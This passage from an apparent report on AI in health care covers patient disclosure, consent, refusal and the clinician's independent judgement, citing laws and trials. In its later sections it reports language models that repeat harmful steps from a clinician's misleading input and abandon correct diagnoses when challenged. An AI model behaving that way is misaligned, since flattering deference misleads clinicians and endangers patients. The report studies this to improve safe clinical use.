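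The explainability requirement is the most open to doubt. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because good trials support their use. Patients in Browning and colleagues' survey similarly cared more about how AI was tested, and how it compared with a pathologist, than about how it was developed. For the mole tool, reliable results on patients like this man may matter more than an explanation of the output. For the home monitor, the nurse needs a much simpler explanation, namely that the last weight dates from Friday.

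Some services won't be able to meet these conditions. If the nurse has 20 minutes for 30 clients, she has 40 seconds for each, which is too short for a clinical review whatever the guidelines require. The care organisation could hire another nurse, reduce the list or use the tool only for clients at lower risk. It might still decide to rely on the green marks for most people, and that may be the best use of one nurse's time. If so, it should record that this was its own decision, tell clients what the nurse does and doesn't check, and take responsibility for the result when a green mark is wrong.

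## Telling patients, asking consent and honouring a refusal

A home care service can tell clients about its monitoring software in a brochure or in a conversation at home. Both might count as informing them, but a client who only got the brochure may never learn that she can object. Signing a form for something else doesn't mean she has agreed to the monitoring. To protect patients' say, a service first has to decide what it will only inform them about and what it will ask their consent for.

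### Four acts that are easy to confuse

| Act | What happens to the man with the mole | What he can do as a result |
|---|---|---|
| General notice | A poster or web page states that the practice uses AI to assess skin photographs | Ask about it, if he has read it |
| Disclosure in the consultation | The GP tells him that an AI tool has assessed his mole and what the result was | Question the result |
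| Consent to the use of AI | The GP asks before she runs the tool and waits for his answer | Refuse the tool and still get an assessment |
| Consent to the use of data | The GP asks whether the developer may keep his photograph to train later versions | Refuse this and still have the tool assess his mole |

None of these is the same as consent to treatment. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* treats as separate questions whether consent to an operation is valid, whether AI's part in the advice is material to that decision, and whether data are processed lawfully. A man who signs a consent form for a biopsy has not thereby agreed to let a software company keep his picture.

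Okolo and González Amador (2023), in *IAC*, also want consent to the use of an AI tool kept separate from consent to outside use of patient data, so that a patient who objects to the outside use can still benefit from the tool. Most proposals are less specific. *Informed Consent in AI-Augmented Dentistry and Dental Research*, a literature review, found that many sources oblige dentists to inform patients about AI, but few specify what patients need to know or how to tell them.

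### What the law already requires

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(1) of the EU's AI Act has required disclosure when a patient interacts directly with an AI system, such as a chatbot. Italy's Law 132/2025 requires disclosure whenever AI is used in a patient's care, as *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* explains. The EU rule alone would not cover the man with the mole, because only his GP interacts with the software.

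Two Texas laws require providers to tell patients when they use AI. Senate Bill 1188 has applied since 1 September 2025 to practitioners who use AI for diagnosis, including recommendations based on a patient's records. Pierce's *New Law Requires Texas Physicians to Disclose AI, Provide Guardians EHR Access* reports that they must tell their patients about this use and review every record the AI creates. House Bill 149 followed on 1 January 2026. According to TMLT's *New AI disclosure requirements for physicians passed into Texas law*, it requires providers to inform patients in plain language by the date of treatment, or as soon as reasonably possible in an emergency.

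Doctors who don't disclose their use of AI as Texas House Bill 149 requires risk civil penalties and the loss of their licences, although the attorney general must first give them 60 days to comply. But the Texas Medical Association's *Physicians Must Disclose AI Use Alongside Existing HIPAA Requirements, Per State Laws* notes that they may disclose it through a link to a web page. That is little more than a general notice, and a patient who doesn't click on the link will not know that AI was used.

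California's law AB 3030, as passed in 2024, requires a disclaimer and instructions for reaching a human on messages that generative AI writes to patients about their clinical information. It took effect in January 2025, according to the law firm Akerman. Messages that a licensed professional has read and reviewed are exempt. This exemption is reasonable only if the professional has time to read each draft carefully.

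Laws that require consent are rarer and mostly concern mental health. *States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) describes a Maine law of April 2026 that requires mental health professionals to get a patient's consent before using AI recording tools. From 1 January 2027, behavioural health professionals in Arizona must obtain and document informed consent before any service that involves AI. In Texas, a dermatologist must tell patients about an AI diagnostic tool but does not need their consent to use it.

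### A procedure for a short appointment

Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, propose a layered procedure that should take 60 to 90 seconds. The suggested opening sentence is "An AI system will assist your clinician; a human remains responsible for your care." A 30-second "AI Fact Label" then covers the tool's purpose, its main limitations and any groups for whom it works less well. Patients who want more detail can follow a link. The clinician checks what the patient has understood and offers a human-only review, which the patient can choose without penalty.

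Li and colleagues don't write out the whole conversation, but here is how it might go for the man with the mole, using invented figures.

| Layer | What the GP says |
|---|---|
| One sentence | "I'd like an AI tool to help me assess your mole, and I'll still be responsible for my advice." |
| Fact label | "The tool has learned from thousands of photographs, and it advises whether you need a specialist. In tests it missed 10 of every 100 melanomas. Its developer tested it on few people with dark skin. It can't feel the mole, and it doesn't know your family history. I'll examine you myself, whatever it shows." |
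| Optional detail | "This code opens a page with the test results and what happens to your photograph." |
| Check of understanding | "To make sure I've explained it properly, can you tell me what the tool does and what it might miss?" |
| Human-only route | "If you'd rather not use it, I'll assess the mole without it, and you won't have to wait any longer." |

The patient's record would then show his choice and the software version. Li and colleagues also want translations, simple language and, in emergencies, a conversation as soon as possible afterwards.

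They have not tested the procedure on patients. They suggest that clinics ask three questions to measure comprehension and have patients rate their trust, with targets of at least 80% comprehension and a median trust of four out of five. The comprehension target is useful, though it could still leave one patient in five confused. The trust target is a mistake, because if a tool misses many melanomas, an accurate label should make patients trust it less, and a clinic could reach the target by leaving out the miss rate.

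The closest experiment tested only labels. In *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues (2026) showed 340 US patients labels for an imaginary smartwatch app that detects an irregular heartbeat. The patients chose between pairs of labels, and in a second experiment they rated four labels one at a time. They agreed that the label was easy to understand in 84% of the ratings, but found it too mentally demanding in 27%. The researchers did not check whether patients had understood the labels correctly, and 78% of those who reported their education had at least a bachelor's degree.

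Some facts changed the patients' choices much more than others. Mentioning regulatory approval made them about 19 percentage points more likely to trust a device. Mentioning that a health professional verifies the results made them 18 points more likely to accept it, and 30 points among those aged 55 or over. External validation by the developer changed trust by only 3 points, although it is one of the best signs of whether a device will work in a new clinic. A label designed to inform patients would therefore emphasise different facts from one designed to win their acceptance.

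Good performance figures raised acceptance by 21 points among patients with high health literacy and by 8 points among those with low health literacy, plausibly because the second group found the numbers less informative. A GP could say "it misses one in ten" instead of showing a sensitivity of 90%, but would still need to check what the patient understood.

Zhu and colleagues compared labels with each other but did not test telling patients nothing, so their results can't show whether patients who are told about AI understand their care better, or refuse it more often, than patients who aren't told. Survey answers may also differ from what people do when a doctor is waiting for their decision. *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence* acknowledges this limitation in its own experiment, which used a hypothetical rash.

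### Every time, or when the clinician thinks it matters?

Many patients want to know before the appointment whether AI will be used. For *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Foresman, Biro and colleagues (2025) held a two-hour discussion of five uses of AI with 17 patients and relatives. One participant wanted time to "think about it and review it beforehand". On a scale from 1 to 5, the group's average comfort was 4.24 for software that takes notes during a visit, 4.00 for AI that helps to read a scan, and 1.68 for a virtual human that delivers a diagnosis.

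The note-taking software was also the only use for which the doctor in the scenario asked permission, which may partly explain its high score. The group was small and unusually well educated (14 of the 17 had a degree), and no one was 75 or older.

Other patients care less about being told when AI is used. In *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence*, two thirds of participants thought it important to hear about every use of AI in their care, but some made an exception for scheduling. One man in *Patients’ and Physicians’ Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he never asks about, but another patient in that study wanted to be told if AI had influenced the doctor's opinion.

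The best argument for leaving disclosure to the clinician is that clinicians already use many aids without telling patients. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a bioinformatician asked whether surgeons should also get permission for each type of suture, and whether a doctor on call at night must disclose having looked something up. If disclosure is a burden, the doctor may not look it up, leaving the patient worse off. Physicians in the same study worried about overwhelming patients and adding paperwork.

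The comparison works for software that corrects the grammar of a letter. It is weaker for the mole tool, because a suture doesn't advise the surgeon on whether to operate. The man could also know something that is relevant to the tool's advice, such as his brother's melanoma, and he is more likely to mention it if he knows the tool doesn't have this information.

Those who want disclosure every time can argue that a doctor can't tell by looking which patients want to know about her tools. Doctors given discretion also easily end up saying nothing, as in the York simulations, where clinicians did not mention the AI in 41 of 53 cases. The best reply is that patients soon stop listening to a warning repeated at every appointment. Spending ninety seconds on it also takes up 15% of a ten-minute appointment, and the man may need that time to talk about his fear of cancer.

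If the practice sends the fact label with the appointment reminder, the GP can save time in the consultation by mentioning the AI in one sentence and asking whether the patient has questions. Sending it early would also suit the patients who wanted to know beforehand. But the message can't replace the conversation, since some patients won't have read it.

*Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* proposes that clinicians generally tell patients when AI meaningfully influences a diagnosis, prognosis or choice of treatment, when it talks to them directly, when their data will be used for purposes beyond ordinary care, or when it adds uncertainty that a reasonable patient would consider important. The service should apply this test to each tool before anyone uses it. Doctors would then have to tell patients about the mole tool, though they could decide how, and would not have to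 mention a spelling checker.

### The right to an explanation

If the man's practice were in the EU and he wanted to know why the tool classified his mole as harmless, Article 86 of the AI Act might help. It gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, if the decision significantly affects them in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation that uses the system has to provide the explanation.

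Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* shows that the right covers only high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act. That list includes software for emergency patient triage, according to *Getting Ready for the EU AI Act in Healthcare* (2025). The law firm Taylor Wessing explains that AI-enabled medical devices count as high-risk under a different list, Annex I. A patient whom triage software put at the back of the emergency queue could therefore use Article 86, but the man with the mole probably could not. Even the triage patient has to wait until 2 December 2027 for the right to have practical effect, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

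Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, already protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where the law allows such a decision, they can ask for a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the outcome, as *The explanation dialogues* (2025) sets out. According to *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026), they are also entitled to some form of explanation after a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in a case about the company Dun & Bradstreet.

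Ankolekar (2026) points out in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI* that human oversight meant to protect patients can weaken their legal position. In most clinical uses of AI, a clinician formally makes the decision, so it isn't "solely" automated and Article 22 doesn't apply. If software alone refused the man a referral, he could demand a human review and an explanation. If his GP signs off on the same refusal, he loses that claim, even if she only glanced at the screen.

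The man could argue that a GP who approves everything adds nothing. Under guidance that European data protection authorities adopted in 2018, a token gesture does not count as human involvement. But he would need evidence of how she works, which a patient rarely has. He can also rely on her ordinary duty to explain her advice. If her only reason is that the software cleared the mole, he at least learns that no person really assessed it.

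Other rules avoid the paradox. Article 86 covers decisions that people make based on an AI's output, though only for Annex III systems. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) points to Convention 108, the Council of Europe's data protection treaty, which gives people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing, even when a decision is not fully automated.

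*A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* suggests building the patient's rights into the software of systems that act alone. An automated insulin system could record whether it changed a dose because of food or exercise and let the patient request the details, which would be much quicker than making a legal claim.

None of these laws specifies what makes an explanation useful to a patient. Ankolekar describes a radiologist whose software shows a heatmap and an 87% probability of cancer, but who can't tell her patient what that result is based on. Ankolekar suggests telling patients what the system recommends, how certain the recommendation is in practical terms, where the system performs worse, and what the alternatives are. The GP could tell the man: "The software recommends against a referral. Among 100 people with this result, about three would have melanoma. It's less reliable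 on dark skin. I can refer you anyway, or we can take another photograph in six weeks." He can use this to decide without knowing how the software works.

### When the patient says no

If the man answers, "I'd rather you didn't use it", the GP needs to know what he objects to. He may not want a company to have his photograph, or he may have read that such tools do worse on skin like his. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) discuss refusals of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. They argue that patients may have good reasons to refuse a model that developers have barely tested on people from their group, and that clinicians shouldn't treat every refusal as a misunderstanding.

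Temsah and colleagues distinguish a patient's claim to keep AI out of their own care from a claim that the hospital must maintain a second, AI-free service. They consider the first claim stronger, especially when privacy or human oversight is at stake. A separate service needs staff, time and equipment that other patients also need. They advise clinicians to clarify the objection, explain where AI contributes, work out which uses they can avoid, describe the alternatives and their drawbacks, and record what they and the patient agree. Okolo and González Amador go further and ask that a non-AI equivalent be available to anyone who refuses.

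In the mole example, a practice can realistically offer equivalent care without the tool. If 40 patients refuse the tool in a year and each needs an extra 15 minutes, a GP spends ten more hours on them. Equivalent care is harder to provide at a hospital that relies on software to sort scans overnight, when one radiologist covers several sites.

An alternative has to meet some practical conditions before patients can really choose it:

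- The GP asks before she runs the tool, since she can't forget a result she has already seen.
- She can still assess a mole competently without it.
- The patient waits no longer and has the same access to a dermatologist. If only the tool can book an urgent appointment, refusing it costs him the referral.
- His record shows what he declined and why, but doesn't call him difficult.
- He hears if the human-only route is likely to be less accurate.

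The last condition complicates a service's promise that patients can refuse "without penalty". The service can promise not to delay a patient's care or treat him worse because he refused. But if the tool finds melanomas that the GP misses, he loses that benefit by refusing, and he can only accept that risk if someone tells him about it.

Some AI cannot be left out of a patient's care. Kuppanda's *Constructs Influencing Patient Perceptions of Use of AI in Medical Imaging Analysis* lists capturing and reconstructing images among the uses of AI. When a scanner relies on AI to turn raw signals into a picture, switching the AI off may leave the radiologist with no image to read. The Hastings Center's *A Patient's Journey with Medical AI* warns that opting out may become impossible as AI becomes deeply embedded in health care.

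A hospital should tell patients about such equipment before the scan, while they can still choose a different test or go elsewhere. It may also be able to honour part of the refusal. The radiologist can read the scan without a second program that marks suspected tumours, and the hospital can keep the scan out of the developer's training data. The hospital needs a list of which uses staff can switch off so that patients get consistent answers, because a receptionist can't work this out during a phone call. Patients can change their minds later, and someone whose capacity fluctuates will need to be asked more than once.

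### Contesting a result

A patient may accept the use of the tool but think its result is wrong. Outside the narrow scope of the GDPR's Article 22, he depends largely on the service's own procedures. NHS patients in England can ask for a second opinion but have no legal right to one. Many might want one, since participants in Zhu and colleagues' experiment agreed in 63% of the ratings that they would seek a second opinion about the smartwatch's results.

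Running the same software on the same photograph again isn't a second opinion, and neither is a colleague who reads "probably benign" before she looks at the mole. Ankolekar cites a study in which incorrect AI suggestions drew radiologists towards the wrong reading of mammograms, however experienced they were. A practice could use the following procedure, which nobody has tested:

1. The man explains what he disputes, and the GP writes it down: "Brother died of melanoma. The tool did not have this information."
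2. The GP corrects any faulty input, such as a blurred photograph.
3. A second clinician examines the mole and notes her opinion before she sees the AI's result or the first GP's conclusion.
4. She has the authority to refer him. By an agreed date, she tells him what she decided and why.

In the United States, the AI output a patient wants to contest may come from an insurer. Silverboard and colleagues report that Washington now lets only licensed or qualified health professionals refuse a treatment request, and that from January 2027 insurers in Utah must tell members whether AI reviews such requests. These laws give patients a human decision to appeal. Clinics have no matching duty to provide a second reader when their own software advises against a referral.

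### Questions to take to an appointment

Okolo and González Amador call their framework IAC, for informing, assessment and consent. They present it as a way to give patients more agency, but the practitioner runs it. The practitioner explains the AI and what happens to the data, asks patients to rate how acceptable they find it and how comfortable they are with it, and then asks for consent, which patients can withdraw at any time. The framework includes 12 sample questions, such as how patients would feel if the technology replaced the practitioner.

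The ratings could bring out worries that a patient wouldn't raise himself. But the framework doesn't specify what should happen if he consents and also ticks "slightly uncomfortable", so the GP may file the answer and carry on. Okolo and González Amador illustrate IAC with three hypothetical settings, in the United States, the Philippines and Kenya, and report no trial. They think it may need expanding for phones, wristbands and sensors, which the 81-year-old woman has at home.

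A guide from the Hastings Center, a US bioethics institute, follows an imaginary patient, Mrs. Jones, who finds a dark spot on her neck. She consults a chatbot, thinking it is human, and software records her appointment without her knowledge. Her doctor examines the spot with a new device and explains that it analyses pictures of skin and is "FDA-approved", but doesn't mention that it uses AI or that it is one of the first of its kind. Another AI system helps shape the treatment advice, and her insurer's algorithm then refuses a follow-up scan. At each stage, the guide raises questions about consent, accuracy and oversight.

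The guide is a good introduction to where AI can turn up in one patient's care. However, its conclusions are written for lawmakers, and many of its questions concern policy, such as whether states should set their own liability rules, which is not a question a patient could put to her doctor. The Hastings Center had policy experts review the guide but presents no evidence on whether patients who read it ask more questions or understand their care better.

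A patient needs something shorter. The man with the mole could take these questions with him:

- Did AI play a part in this, and what did it recommend?
- What did you see yourself, and do you agree with it?
- How often does it miss a melanoma in people like me?
- What else could we do?
- If I don't want to rely on it, who else can look at the mole, and how soon?

A list of questions like this is easy to provide, but it helps confident patients most and makes patients responsible for finding out what the GP should have told them anyway. It also works only if the GP knows the answers. If she can't answer the third question, the practice should get the figures from the developer before using the tool on anyone else.

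## Keeping the clinician's judgement independent

The man with the mole can usefully ask his GP "What did you see yourself?" only if she has formed her own opinion. A second reader helps because two readers tend to make different mistakes. Suppose the AI tool misses 10 of every 100 melanomas and the GP, working alone, misses 20. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 2 in 100 melanomas (0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02). If she always adopts the tool's answer, they will miss 10. In practice their mistakes overlap because some melanomas look harmless to everyone, but her own reading still adds less the more she copies the tool.

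A clinician's judgement is independent here if she reaches it without seeing the AI's answer. She may change her mind afterwards, and she should if the tool has detected something she missed.

### How AI advice alters a diagnosis

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first answer a person sees. A GP who reads "probably benign" before she looks at the mole starts from that answer and needs a reason to move away from it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to give the system credibility, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

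| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms that came with a false suggestion. The effect may be a different size in a hospital, because the researchers made up the suggestions and nearly a third of the later ones were false.

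A doctor who already has an answer may also search less. The GP might not ask about the man's family or check the rest of his back. The evidence for this is thinner. *Large language models in emergency medicine education* warns that trainees may form fewer hypotheses of their own, but some of the papers supporting this warning are surveys and opinion pieces.

AI advice can raise doctors' confidence more than their accuracy. Chatbots sound sure of themselves, though *Augmentation or erosion?* found no study that directly tested whether fluent text makes automation bias worse. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) hints at the gap between confidence and accuracy. Of the doctors who answered before they saw the AI's opinion, 97% agreed that its recommendations made them more confident in their list of diagnoses. Their scores for the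 final diagnosis and next steps improved in 36% of cases and fell in 8%. Some of the extra confidence was justified, because many answers had been right from the start, but doctors can't tell which ones just from feeling confident.

Training seems an obvious remedy. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate their output critically. Between June and August 2025, the doctors diagnosed six written cases and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the doctors consulted ChatGPT.

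The doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If those averages cover all six cases and the two groups did equally well on the three unaltered ones, the errors lowered scores by about 28 points on the other three. The course didn't protect these doctors well enough. It may still have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

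### Five questions about design

If training is not enough, the tool itself may have to change. In 2025, Joann Elmore, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, and her colleagues Tad Brunyé and Stephen Mitroff published five guiding questions in the *Journal of the American Medical Informatics Association*. UCLA Health's *Researchers pose five guiding questions to improve the use of artificial intelligence* lists the questions and the reasons for them. This report adds the mole examples.

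1. **What type and format of information should the AI present?** Format affects a doctor's attention, accuracy and possible biases. A coloured patch on the photograph draws the GP's eye to one edge of the mole and perhaps away from the other.
2. **Should the information appear immediately, after the doctor's initial review, or when she switches it on?** Immediate information can bias her reading, while a delay may help her keep her skills.
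3. **How does the AI show how it reached its answer?** It could mark the features it ruled in or out, or offer a "what-if" explanation, such as how the result would change if the mole were one even colour.
4. **How does the AI affect bias and complacency?** A doctor who leans on it too much may think less critically and let the right diagnosis slip by.
5. **What are the risks of relying on it for years?** She may lose diagnostic abilities that she once had.

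The questions are meant to guide research and development, not a GP's decisions about individual patients. Elmore and her colleagues want researchers to compare designs in clinics and track how doctors' skills develop. The question of timing has received the most direct tests so far.

### Who should go first

The usual advice is that the doctor records her own assessment before seeing the AI's. In an early test, *Who Goes First?* (2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read images with the AI's findings on the screen either from the beginning or only later. They agreed with the AI more when they saw its findings from the beginning. The AI was more accurate than they were, but this improved their accuracy very little because they also accepted its mistakes. Both methods took about the same time.

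Everett and colleagues made the comparison with 70 American doctors, nearly all specialists in internal medicine. Each had one hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The researchers randomly assigned sessions to one of two procedures. In the first, 27 doctors saw the AI's diagnoses before giving their own. The other 43 answered first, using ordinary resources such as Google or PubMed, then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its opinion, and revised or kept their answers. Graders scored the answers without knowing which group they came from.

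| | Average score |
|---|---|
| Doctors with ordinary resources only | 75% |
| Doctors who answered first, after seeing the AI's opinion | 82% |
| Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first | 85% |
| AI alone | 87% |

Both procedures beat ordinary resources, but the three-point difference between them could easily be chance, because the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about ten points. For the final diagnosis and next steps, seeing the AI first was better by 8.9 points, which counts against recommending the opposite order.

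This result depends on the AI being good. It scored 87% alone and the researchers planted no errors, so doctors who followed it were usually right to do so. A trial with so little bad advice can't show how well a method protects doctors from it. The gain among the doctors who answered first may also not all be due to the AI, since only they had to reconsider each case. Some would probably have improved their answers on a second look without any AI, and the trial did not measure how many.

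Clinicians who make their own diagnosis first can still adopt an AI's wrong suggestion. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), junior specialists reached a diagnosis on their own before reviewing the AI's suggestions. Their accuracy rose substantially, as did that of doctors in another arrangement who received the AI's input while still reasoning. But some of the specialists who had been right at first switched to a wrong suggestion.

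In the trial by Everett and colleagues, doctors who answered before seeing the AI's answer took 57 seconds longer per case, a difference that might be due to chance. Excluding six participants who had not followed the instructions increased the difference to 92 seconds and made it statistically significant. A GP would not need that long to write "irregular edge, two colours, would refer" about a single mole.

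On this evidence, recording an opinion first makes doctors agree less with the AI, but no trial has shown that it leads to fewer errors than seeing the AI's advice first. It is still worth doing, because without that record neither the GP nor anyone who reviews her work can find out how the tool affects her judgement. Everett and colleagues could count the 12 cases in which a doctor's decisions got worse after the AI's advice only because the doctor had already written down the better answer.

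It is hard for doctors to form their own judgement first when an AI assistant makes suggestions during the consultation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a voice-based assistant that did this while doctors were still questioning the patient and forming hypotheses, and reports a sign of over-reliance. A practice that uses such an assistant could set it to withhold suggestions until the doctor asks for them.

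### Writing an opinion down is different from showing it to the AI

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the doctors who answered first also gave their answers to the AI. The researchers had told the system to analyse each case independently, but it often didn't. In a comparison of 29 cases from each group, the AI's list contained all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of cases when it had seen them, and in 3% when it had not. A doctor who reads such a list will take it as independent agreement, although it partly repeats her own opinion.

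Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, examined this on a larger scale. They took 61 difficult cases published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* and gave them to eight language models in 21 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the model did before it answered. Each model received a case in three versions:

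- the case alone
- the case with an expert's reasoning, which included the correct diagnosis
- the case with misleading reasoning from an imagined inexperienced clinician, which left out the correct diagnosis and recommended some harmful steps

The expert's input raised the models' chance of listing the correct diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points. Much of this gain may come from the models repeating the answer, which was in the text they received. Misleading input lowered the chance by an average of 5.4 points. The losses varied widely, from 29.8 points for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to none for one version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

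The models also passed on dangerous advice. Clinicians had rated how much harm each misleading step could do. Over multiple runs, GPT-4o repeated 77.8% of the potentially fatal steps at least once, and the Gemini version repeated 11.1%. So a doctor who tells the AI about a bad plan may get it back as if it were the AI's independent advice.

Arguing with the AI is no better as a check. When GPT-4o had chosen a wrong diagnosis and the simulated clinician argued for the right one, it switched every time, but it also switched in 97% of cases when it was right and the clinician argued for a plausible wrong one. Versions of GPT-5 that reasoned for longer switched for only about 6 or 7% of the wrong arguments, but they also switched for only about 27% of the correct ones. A GP who types "are you sure?" and gets an apology therefore learns very little about whether the original diagnosis was right.

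"Give your opinion first" is good advice if it means that the doctor writes down her view before she reads the AI's. It is poor advice if it means typing that view into the AI before asking for a second opinion. A practice can avoid the confusion with this order:

1. The GP saves her assessment where the AI can't read it.
2. The AI analyses the case without her diagnosis or plan.
3. She opens its answer and compares the two.
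4. If she then wants to discuss the case with the AI, she keeps its original answer, so that she can see whether it changed because of new facts or because she objected.

The software can do the second step while the GP is still writing, so the procedure need not delay the patient. An AI tool that sees only a photograph of the mole already works independently of her judgement. Removing the word "benign" from her notes won't make a chatbot that reads them fully independent, because they contain only what she thought worth asking and writing down.

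Some software has to see the doctor's plan because its job is to criticise it. Lopez and colleagues tested ways to make this safer. In three of the models, adding a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" largely restored the accuracy lost to misleading input and kept the benefit of expert input, but it did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous steps. They also ran each case 20 times and kept only the recommendations that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the repetition of potentially fatal steps from 32.1% to 5.3% across the models and retained 73.1% of the helpful steps.

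No doctor made a decision in these simulations, so they show that the methods improve the AI's output, not that patients receive better care. A clinic would also have to repeat the test on the model it uses, because the differences between models were larger than the effects of most methods.

### Reasons against the answer, and signs of doubt

Explanations usually give reasons in favour of the AI's answer. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a study by Jabbour and colleagues in which systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. This result is plausible because a highlighted area on a scan looks like evidence even when the AI's conclusion is wrong.

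Asking for reasons *against* the answer should work better in theory, because it makes the doctor consider a second possibility. The GP could ask herself, or the AI, what she would expect to see if the mole were a melanoma after all. Everett and colleagues built a system that did something similar. It showed the doctor's diagnoses beside its own, marked where they differed and listed the evidence for and against each.

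An earlier trial in 2024 used the same cases and scoring with an ordinary chatbot. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the chatbot scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that was not significant, although the AI alone did much better. Everett and colleagues attribute the larger gains in their own trial to the design of their system, but their participants also had more experience with generative AI. Only 8% had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial. No trial has yet compared doctors given the counterarguments with doctors given the same advice without them, so it remains unknown whether the counterarguments reduce errors.

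Showing uncertainty is better supported by evidence. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, three of which contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. Half of the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others first learned how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, then saw a numerical rating from three other language models and a red, yellow or green light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the first group (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

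This method has the most direct evidence of any that it reduces errors when the advice is bad, but that evidence comes only from written cases. The trial tested the general accuracy figure and the light together, so a hospital can't know whether it needs both. Planted errors may also be unusually easy for other language models to detect. If several models make the same mistake, for example because they were all trained on the same outdated guideline, the light will be green and the doctor may check less than she would without it.

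A tool can show uncertainty in more useful ways than with a colour. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe software that lists several possible treatments, what must be true for each to be suitable, and what to do if a test result rules one out. They gave cases to 250 doctors, whose written plans scored 53.4 out of 100 without help, 61.1 with a reference search and 66.3 with the software. The score measured how fully a plan covered the points an expert panel considered necessary.

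A fuller plan isn't necessarily safer, and the study did not follow any patients. Several of its authors work for the company that developed the software. For the mole, the equivalent would be "no referral needed, provided it has not grown in the last three months". The GP can check that condition by asking the patient, so it is more useful to her than "87% confident".

### What happened in Kenyan clinics

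In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) report a trial at 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without an AI assistant. Clinical officers have a three-year diploma and often treat patients without a senior colleague to consult. The 103 officers saw 9,691 patients in the trial between April and July 2025.

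The clinician makes an entry first, and the tool, AI Consult, then comments on it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study of the same tool, explains that AI Consult runs at decision points such as diagnosis and treatment. A green light means no action is needed, yellow gives advice, and red requires the clinician to review the entry. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* adds that the clinicians were free not to follow the advice.

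The trial's main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, which experts judged from each patient's case. Treatment failed in 2.2% of patients with the AI and 2.0% without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the AI, but the plausible range ran from 13 fewer to one more. The researchers therefore found no proven benefit for patients, and no sign of harm. Many people who visit such clinics recover whatever the clinician does, so even a real improvement in decisions would be hard to detect. The University of Birmingham estimates that detecting modest effects on deaths or hospital admissions could take more than 100,000 patients.

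The clinicians' recorded decisions improved. Reviewers who didn't know whether the AI had been involved examined 2,000 visits. With the tool, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 74% higher and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 71% higher. Clinicians may partly have learned to write fuller notes for software that reads them, but that would not easily explain better treatment plans. The median consultation lasted 11 minutes in both groups. Giving the AI's opinion after the clinician's own is therefore practical in a busy clinic and better than giving no AI opinion, at least for what clinicians write down. The trial did not compare it with showing the AI's opinion first.

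The red alerts complicate the case for independence. Experts reviewed 1,000 of them and considered the AI's advice mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 918. Clinicians followed it fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The experts considered the clinician's choice justified in only 284 cases. Since most of the advice was sound, clinicians probably ignored good warnings more often than they followed bad ones. These visits are not typical, because the software had already flagged a problem in the clinician's notes. But a clinic that trains its staff only to resist the AI could lead them to ignore more good warnings.

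### Keeping in practice

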